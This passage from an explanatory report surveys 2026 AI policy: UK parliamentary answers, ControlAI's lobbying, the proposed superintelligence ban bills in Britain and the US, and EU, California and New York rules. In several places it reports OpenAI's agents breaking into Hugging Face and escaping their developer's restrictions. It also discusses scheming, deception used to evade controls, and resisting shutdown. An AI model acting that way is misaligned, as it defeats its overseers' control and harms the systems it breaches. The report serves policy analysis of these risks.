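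In September Goldsmith asked in writing what the government was discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Minister | On the prospect or the danger | On rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Leong | Some experts think AGI could arrive by 2030 | "most AI should be regulated at the point of use" |
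| 26 January | Baroness Lloyd | People debate what superintelligence means and "whether it is achievable" | "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" |
| 29 January | Baroness Lloyd | "novel risks"; the future is uncertain | "most AI systems are regulated at the point of use" |
| 3 February | Lord Leong | Some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 | "We will legislate where necessary" |
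| 28 September | Lord Wood | "serious risks" | "most AI systems are regulated at the point of use" |

The answers on timing vary, but probably not because the policy did. Leong and Lloyd seem to have summarised different parts of the same disagreement among experts. Leong's promise to legislate "where necessary" sounds firmer than the other answers, but he named no condition that would make legislation necessary.

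The answers on rules hardly changed. Wood repeated almost word for word the main sentence on domestic policy that Lloyd had used eight months earlier. In between, Britain had changed prime minister and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wood did not use the word "superintelligence" either, although the question was about it, and he named no talks on regulating it. Ministers gave similar answers in the Commons. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that on 20 May an MP asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments to enforceable standards, and the minister began with the regulations that apply at the point of use.

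The language about danger changed in the autumn. In January, Lloyd said superintelligence might not be achievable. In October, Narayan, the AI minister, told a press conference that "we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He brought the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They wrote that AI self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", in passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed, though they were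 highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his warning with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails.

Burnham had now accepted much of what Hunt's side argued in January. He agreed that the danger might be close and that control was not assured, and he wanted an international agreement, but he did not propose a moratorium. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. A company could still refuse both without breaking any law.

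### ControlAI's part in the debates

Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI in their speeches on 29 January. Three weeks earlier, Fairfax had thanked the group for its support "in preparing this speech", and Baroness Ritchie had credited its advisers' briefings. Peers often use outside help, and these four acknowledged it, but having help from the same group affects how much weight to give to the similarity of their arguments.

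García Martínez of ControlAI says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. She started with no contacts in Parliament, and staffers and MPs warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters because lawmakers introduced her to their colleagues. The backers of ControlAI's campaign include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

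By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The 93 are about 6% of the members of the two Houses. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports these figures. It is a favourable assessment, and its two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. It also reports that about half of the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed up afterwards. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, so the rate across Parliament would probably be lower.

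Signatories of the British statement agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should bring in "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but signing it doesn't amount to supporting a ban. Its sentence about extinction only reports what scientists and company heads have said. In the January debate, Clement-Jones said ControlAI's campaign had the backing of more than 100 parliamentarians, then listed a ban on superintelligence among its proposals. A listener could have concluded that all of them wanted the ban. Some certainly do, but the statement doesn't show how many.

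Some of the wording also recurred. On 29 January Foster spoke of systems capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability". Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, used nearly the same phrase in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. It appears again in an amendment that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted in March with ControlAI's input. The amendment, to a cybersecurity bill, would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. By September the government had rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026), ControlAI also drafted Sobel's later bill to ban superintelligence.

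Several peers drew on the same briefings and the same few quotations from Anthropic's executives, MI5 and AISI, so counting each speech as an independent assessment would overstate the evidence for the risk. That evidence has to come from the technical research.

That doesn't make the speakers insincere. Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), claims in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the campaign "led to" both January debates in the Lords. It may well have helped, but Fairfax said he had first raised the subject in the House in his twenties, and Clement-Jones had co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years. Tarassenko said he had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute before concluding that a moratorium was unenforceable. Thanks in a speech are also an imperfect guide to who has had help. Berger did not mention ControlAI when she asked her question in February,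 yet by July she was "leading the charge" for its campaign, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*. She may have taken on that role after asking the question.

Other groups were also lobbying. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 by thanking the campaign group PauseAI (Westminster Brief, *AI Safety*). He spoke in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs where no votes take place (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

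AI companies and their allies concentrated on ministers. lgonza's assessment, which uses government disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with them about AI and roughly one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the count doesn't show what was discussed. If shared briefings are a reason to be careful with the peers' speeches, the same care should apply to the government's replies. Three weeks apart, Leong and Lloyd gave almost identical sentences about the next five, 10 or 20 years, presumably because officials had written them.

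### Canada, the United States and the European Parliament

ControlAI also took the campaign to Canada. Its *Work in Canada* reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, which would be about a quarter of the federal parliament. In June 2026 it launched a public statement backed by 33 politicians. Many of the 33 are Bloc Québécois MPs, on whose behalf their colleague Martin Champoux signed. The other names in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Liberals, Conservatives and senators, among them the former cabinet ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson.

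The Canadian text goes further than the British one by calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. It defines such AI by its potential to act on its own in ways that undermine national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". This definition almost settles the case for a ban, since few politicians would defend building such a thing. Someone who thinks that AI could surpass humans and remain controllable would have to reject the definition first. ControlAI later adapted the page for Germany, but the *Campaign Statement* there, which was about protecting Germans, still ended with what "Canada should negotiate".

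Canadian parliamentary committees also heard evidence on superintelligence, again from witnesses linked to ControlAI's campaign. In a hearing published by the Canadian House of Commons, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, asked Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. The next witness, Gabriel Alfour, had helped found ControlAI. Leahy also warned a Canadian Senate committee of risks "up to and including human extinction". Miotti's report claims that ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings in Ottawa.

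None of this committed the Canadian government to anything. The government published an AI strategy the day after the lawmakers' campaign began. Avi Lewis, who leads the New Democrats, an opposition party, attacked the strategy as "heavy on hype". According to NDP (2026), he objected that it would greatly increase business use of AI with no concern for workers.

In the United States, heads of AI companies and AI researchers first brought the subject into hearings. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, chairman Richard Blumenthal read an old warning by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded about jobs. Altman also proposed an agency to license the most capable models, which Congress has not created. In July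 2023, Bengio told the same subcommittee that AI could match humans within two decades and possibly within a few years.

Some members have since asked about loss of control more directly. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with could emerge if any country, including the United States, lost control. After the Hugging Face incident, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", as reported in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. His letter set a deadline of 1 October, but a company is not legally required to answer a senator's letter, though it would have to obey a subpoena from a congressional committee.

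There is less to report from the European Parliament. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told its members in February 2026 that eight out of ten top AI researchers believed AGI would lead to a loss of control, according to PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary*. This is a campaign group's account of what a witness said, so it is weak evidence of the members' own views.

### Promises and silences on the record

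Debate records are most useful for comparing ministers' statements with their earlier ones. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. On 26 January 2026, Clement-Jones reminded Lloyd that 18 months had passed without a consultation or a draft law. Lloyd said the government did not speculate about future legislation. On 8 January, Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, had complained that the same delay was bad for business because companies had to prepare for heavy rules that might never come.

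On 3 February Clement-Jones quoted Lloyd's praise of the Council of Europe's AI convention to Leong and asked when Britain would ratify it and so be bound by its duties. Leong talked about Britain's international leadership and gave no date. Members could ask again, and select committees could follow up in writing, as MPs on the Commons science committee did after the Hugging Face incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), but these questions could not force the government to legislate or ratify.

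The transcripts do not reliably show what ministers privately believe, because a minister reading out an agreed line may think the risk is greater or smaller than the line suggests. Nor do they reliably show what the House of Lords wants. The ten peers who spoke on 29 January, out of more than 800 members, chose to take part, and there was no vote to show how the rest would have answered Hunt's question.

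## Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Alex Sobel in London, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in Washington, introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Neither bill has become law, and neither government supports a ban. The drafts still show how their sponsors would define superintelligence, who would enforce a ban, and how the law would treat work that only leads towards superintelligence.

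### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP who is not a minister make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

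An MP can introduce a bill this way with only a title and supply the text later. ControlAI, which drafted this bill, had released a full version by the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The details below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that MPs could still change.

The draft makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligent system, to help someone else develop one, or to deploy or operate one. Enforcing this only after such a system existed would be too late, so most of the draft covers what it calls precursors.

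One precursor is computing power, and large suppliers of it would have to keep a register of their customers and report to the Home Secretary. The draft also lists four skills that suggest a model is nearing superintelligence: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A company could therefore commit the main offence by training a model to break into networks by itself, even if the aim was to find and fix their weaknesses.

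The draft also bans automated AI research, and this ban would probably have the most immediate effect. AI could still write code for a plan that a person had approved in advance at each important stage, but it could not choose the direction or methods of the research without that approval. Companies that already rely heavily on AI to build AI would have to prove that people were really making these decisions.

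An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would have to confiscate the models involved and usually destroy them. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

Inspectors could demand access to a model and test it without the company watching, whereas AISI needs a company's consent. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. The draft has some errors that government lawyers would have to fix, such as a citation to the wrong subsection in the clause on penalties for ignoring safety precautions.

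The ban would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but the draft includes any activity for which a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place there. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, probably could not avoid the law by training its models in American data centres.

The Home Secretary would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, but could fulfil this duty without any other state agreeing. The related duties are more specific. The government would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half-year, and MPs could check whether it had done so. It would also have to write emergency plans, rehearse them every six months, and report to Parliament annually on its efforts to negotiate.

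On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others.

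The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement, which more politicians endorsed but which called only for binding regulation. The letter's signatories make up about 5% of the members of the two Houses.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but it left room for narrower measures on risks to national security. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported this response on the day Sobel introduced the bill.

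The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. On Fridays set aside for backbenchers' bills, the Commons takes them in order, and Ten Minute Rule bills are usually near the end of the list. Once time runs out, a single MP's objection can stop a bill from advancing. A second reading date is therefore weak evidence that MPs will debate a bill, let alone vote on it.

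### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, the date of the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some reports, including MeriTalk's, say they introduced it on 3 September, but the press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

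Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The bill's main clause would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. The ban also covers acquiring and distributing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' description includes no provision for lifting the ban if scientists later agree that superintelligence is safe. In this respect the bill is stricter than the prohibition the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025, which would end once its conditions were met.

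A separate clause pauses work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Its length would therefore depend on politics as well as safety. The Senate could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, while a president who disliked regulation would have a strong reason to staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules.

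After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and each system would need approval before deployment. With advice from a board of scientists, the department would monitor frontier models throughout their development. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. It could also order a company to disable a system or disconnect it from the internet.

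People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would force companies that broke the law to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The last clause would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through treaties, work with allies and export controls. Judging by the sponsors' description, this clause is vaguer than its British equivalent and sets no schedule of meetings against which to check the government's efforts.

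The sponsors relied heavily on the companies' promises when they announced the bill. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and cites similar promises from Meta and Anthropic. It argues that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honour its promise. The companies had promised to stop if their safeguards failed. The bill would replace those promises with a binding and much stricter rule, because its pause would apply even if the safeguards worked.

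### Testing instead of banning

A year earlier, on 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) had introduced a milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

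The testers would look for loss-of-control scenarios, scheming (an AI deceiving the people who oversee it) and threats to critical infrastructure, among other things. Within 360 days of the law passing, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to an AI-generated summary from Quiver Quantitative.

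Hawley and Blumenthal want to collect evidence before deciding how strict the rules should be, whereas Sanders and Casar think the evidence already justifies a ban. The testing bill would still impose a binding duty, and the American government would no longer have to rely on the test results that companies choose to share. But if a test showed that a model was close to escaping human control, Congress might need to pass another law before anyone could stop its development, and passing it could take longer than training the next model.

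### What would count as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition between their two announcements in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, contains the earlier version. The later one is in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk relied on the earlier version when it reported that the bill would cover AI that merely matches humans.

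| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so; or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
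| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | AI that exceeds humans across most domains; or AI that can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (S. 2938) | AI that, among other things, can work autonomously for long periods and match or exceed human cognitive performance |

The British definition doesn't mention intelligence. It would cover a superhuman system that obeyed its owners perfectly, if it could overpower the state. It might also cover a fairly unintelligent program that was extremely good at disabling police computers. The draft is unclear about whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one.

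A system that was superhuman only in mathematics would be legal under the wording of 23 September, because mathematics is one domain. It could have been illegal under the wording of 3 September, which refers to "domains or tasks", because mathematics includes many tasks. In Britain, its status would depend on what it could do with mathematics. Proving theorems about prime numbers would not make it qualify, but being able to break the codes protecting military communications might.

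A large team of ordinary models is harder to classify because "system" could mean one model or the whole team. Each model might be below human level in most domains while a thousand working together exceeded it. The British definition seems better suited here because it is based on what the system could do to the state. OpenAI's agents showed in July that a team can form without anyone planning it, so it would also be unclear who had developed the illegal system, or when.

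The last case is a model that its developer has kept within the law but that a customer could easily improve, for example by removing its safeguards or connecting it to better tools. The 3 September wording explicitly covers such a model, but the 23 September description omits the phrase that does so. A company could then publish a model just below the legal threshold and leave someone else to modify it past that point. Keeping the phrase, however, would require developers to predict every easy modification that anyone might find. The British draft instead punishes people who recklessly help others to develop superintelligence.

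### Whether current models already qualify

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released a new model, Astra. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra is AGI in the usual sense, the sponsors' wording that day would have banned it, although it was already on sale.

In the UN panel's July report, AI agents still trailed human researchers on eight-hour engineering tasks, which is some evidence against Brockman's description. Models have improved since then, but a developer could still argue that an AI doesn't match human performance if it loses track of long projects.

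Which systems the bills would ban depends largely on which humans a court would use for comparison, and the sponsors' summaries do not specify this. Frontier models already do better than the average adult at a wide range of written work, mathematics and programming, but beating the leading expert in each field would be much harder. If the standard were an average adult, a prosecutor would have a strong case against today's best models under the "match or exceed" wording. The change to "exceeds" and "most domains" narrows the ban, but it could still cover some of these models under the same standard. A legislator who wants to ban only future systems would need to specify the standard.

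### What the compute threshold catches

The American pause avoids these arguments by counting training operations. During training, a model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

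training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is therefore

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, with almost four times the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the model would count as advanced AI under the bill. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to trigger extra duties, not to stop development. Hawley and Blumenthal set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket. Meta would have needed to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

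A company can calculate in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, but computation is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Sanders–Casar threshold, so the pause would not have covered V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B, which the pause would have covered, on most benchmarks.

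As training methods improve, more models of a given ability will fall below a fixed threshold for training computation. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which transfers some of the ability with much less computation. The threshold also does not count the computation a company uses after training to let a model reason for longer or to run thousands of copies together.

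A threshold could also cover a model that poses little danger, such as an unremarkable one that its developers trained inefficiently. This matters more for Sanders and Casar, who would halt the model's development, than for Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill would mostly subject it to unnecessary testing.

A compute threshold is therefore best used to choose which models to examine first. Both American bills partly account for its limits. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a different definition of an advanced system, subject to approval by Congress. Sanders and Casar's permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so a superintelligence trained with very little compute would still be illegal.

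### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Vagueness is a serious problem in laws that can send people to prison for 20 years or for life. The sponsors mostly address this by leaving the details to officials. In America the new department would write the rules with scientific advice. In Britain the Home Secretary would specify the precautions that developers must take, and explain to Parliament why they were adequate and no stricter than necessary. Detailed regulations can make a vague law workable, as they do in other technical fields. They would help less with the British offence of improving a dangerous skill. Under ControlAI's draft, the official thresholds would be evidence, but not conclusive proof, that an improvement was "material", so researchers could follow them and still be unsure whether they had stayed within the law.

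A national ban might also let rivals take the lead. According to the Associated Press, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slows down. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do the same with China. Casar also appealed to the Cold War in an interview (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*).

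The comparison with Reagan's arms talks supports negotiating with China, but not pausing first. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to scrap their countries' intermediate-range missiles together. The Sanders–Casar pause would start immediately, whatever China did, so the United States would give up some bargaining power before talks began. The sponsors could reply that a pause would show China that America was serious, and that export controls on chips would limit how far China could get ahead. Whether that would be enough depends on how long the pause lasted and how strictly the government enforced the controls.

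In Britain, Sobel argued that a country would lose sovereignty by building superintelligence, rather than gain an advantage. He told MPs that a superintelligence on British soil would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If he is right that superintelligence could not be controlled, there is no advantage in being the first to build it. The argument is weaker for the broader parts of his bill, since a country could gain a good deal from powerful AI that falls short of superintelligence. In an article for PoliticsHome, he also argued that delaying international talks increases the danger.

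Critics can also object that a ban would give up the benefits of better AI. Sobel accepts that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but says superintelligence is different because it would not be a tool. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the American bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This is a reasonable answer for superintelligence itself, because people could still build it later if they found a way to control it, but they might not be able to reverse a catastrophe.

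One objection to the American pause is that it would stop work on general-purpose models far below superintelligence. Some of those models could help with medicine or science, and people would miss out on those benefits during the pause. The sponsors would have to argue that these losses are worth accepting because nobody can predict which new model will be the dangerous one.

### Prospects

In September the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

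The Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. After the election Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban, as the bill does. But both versions of the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce them again. Even if the new Congress passed a ban, Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need many Republicans to join them to reach the two-thirds of votes in each house required to override him.

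The election result is also weak evidence that voters want a ban. Landes reports that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed, but says the main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

Compulsory testing has a better chance of becoming law than a ban. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill already has a sponsor from each party, and an outline from the office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an evaluation programme with the same name and in the same department as the one in that bill. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up existing bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Like a ban, a testing law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, but Republicans who reject a ban could vote for testing without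 agreeing that anyone should stop building AI.

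## Laws and government orders already in force

No major AI power has a law in force that bans superintelligence or limits how capable an AI system may become. Developers have some legal duties concerning loss of control, mainly in the European Union and California, and New York's will start on 1 January 2027. These duties are mostly to assess the risk, publish a plan for managing it and report accidents. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, although for a few weeks in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

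### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced abilities and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A developer can try to prove otherwise, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below the threshold if it considers the model just as capable. The same rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

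The developer of such a model must test it (which includes trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. The articles that create these duties do not mention loss of control, but a recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. A court could use the recital to interpret the duties, but the recital imposes no duties of its own.

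The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act's binding duties. The Code itself is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs responsible for the safety chapter. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is closer to the UN panel's broad one than to the one in the International AI Safety Report.

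A company that follows the Code starts by writing down how much risk it would accept, usually in terms of what a model can do. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with the limits it set. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process, and it must not go ahead until the risk is acceptable. On paper this is the closest thing in force to a moratorium, because a company that could not make a model safe enough would have to stop, but the company largely decides what counts as safe enough. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, whereas aviation regulators set one for aircraft failures.

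The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now investigate companies, order them to correct problems and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with €50 billion in revenue, that would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model for evaluation, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

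The European Commission's AI Office prefers private technical talks with developers, and the Commission does not plan to start with fines. The Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Starting with talks is reasonable when most of the expertise is inside the companies, but outsiders cannot tell whether the talks have led any company to change what it does.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the package postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, until December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The timetable for the rules on systemic risk stayed the same.

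The Act's most serious gap is that it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), by contrast, describes model evaluation as integral to a model's entire life. If a company that had not signed the Code had an accident like OpenAI's while testing an unreleased model, it could argue that the Act did not apply.

### California and New York

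California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that this could happen through a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that they get around human oversight. The company must regularly send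 the state summaries of its assessments of internal use. California therefore addresses development inside the company more directly than the EU does.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. The law makes a voluntary commitment binding for as long as the company keeps it in its framework. The company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to halt development.

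Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

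Under this wording, the Hugging Face incident may not have been reportable, even though it is the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's restrictions. The clause on loss of control would not apply because nobody was hurt. The clause on deception might apply, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely acted without OpenAI noticing.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for later violations (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A company with $50 billion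 in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the fine itself is unlikely to deter it much.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this ban with disclosure requirements.

New York has assigned particular officials to apply the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services opened registration on 10 November, and that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit a week later. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. There is a case for the exemption,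 since a report could describe a weakness that others might exploit, but it also prevents independent researchers from using the reports to judge whether accidents are becoming more frequent.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

### Federal attempts to override the states

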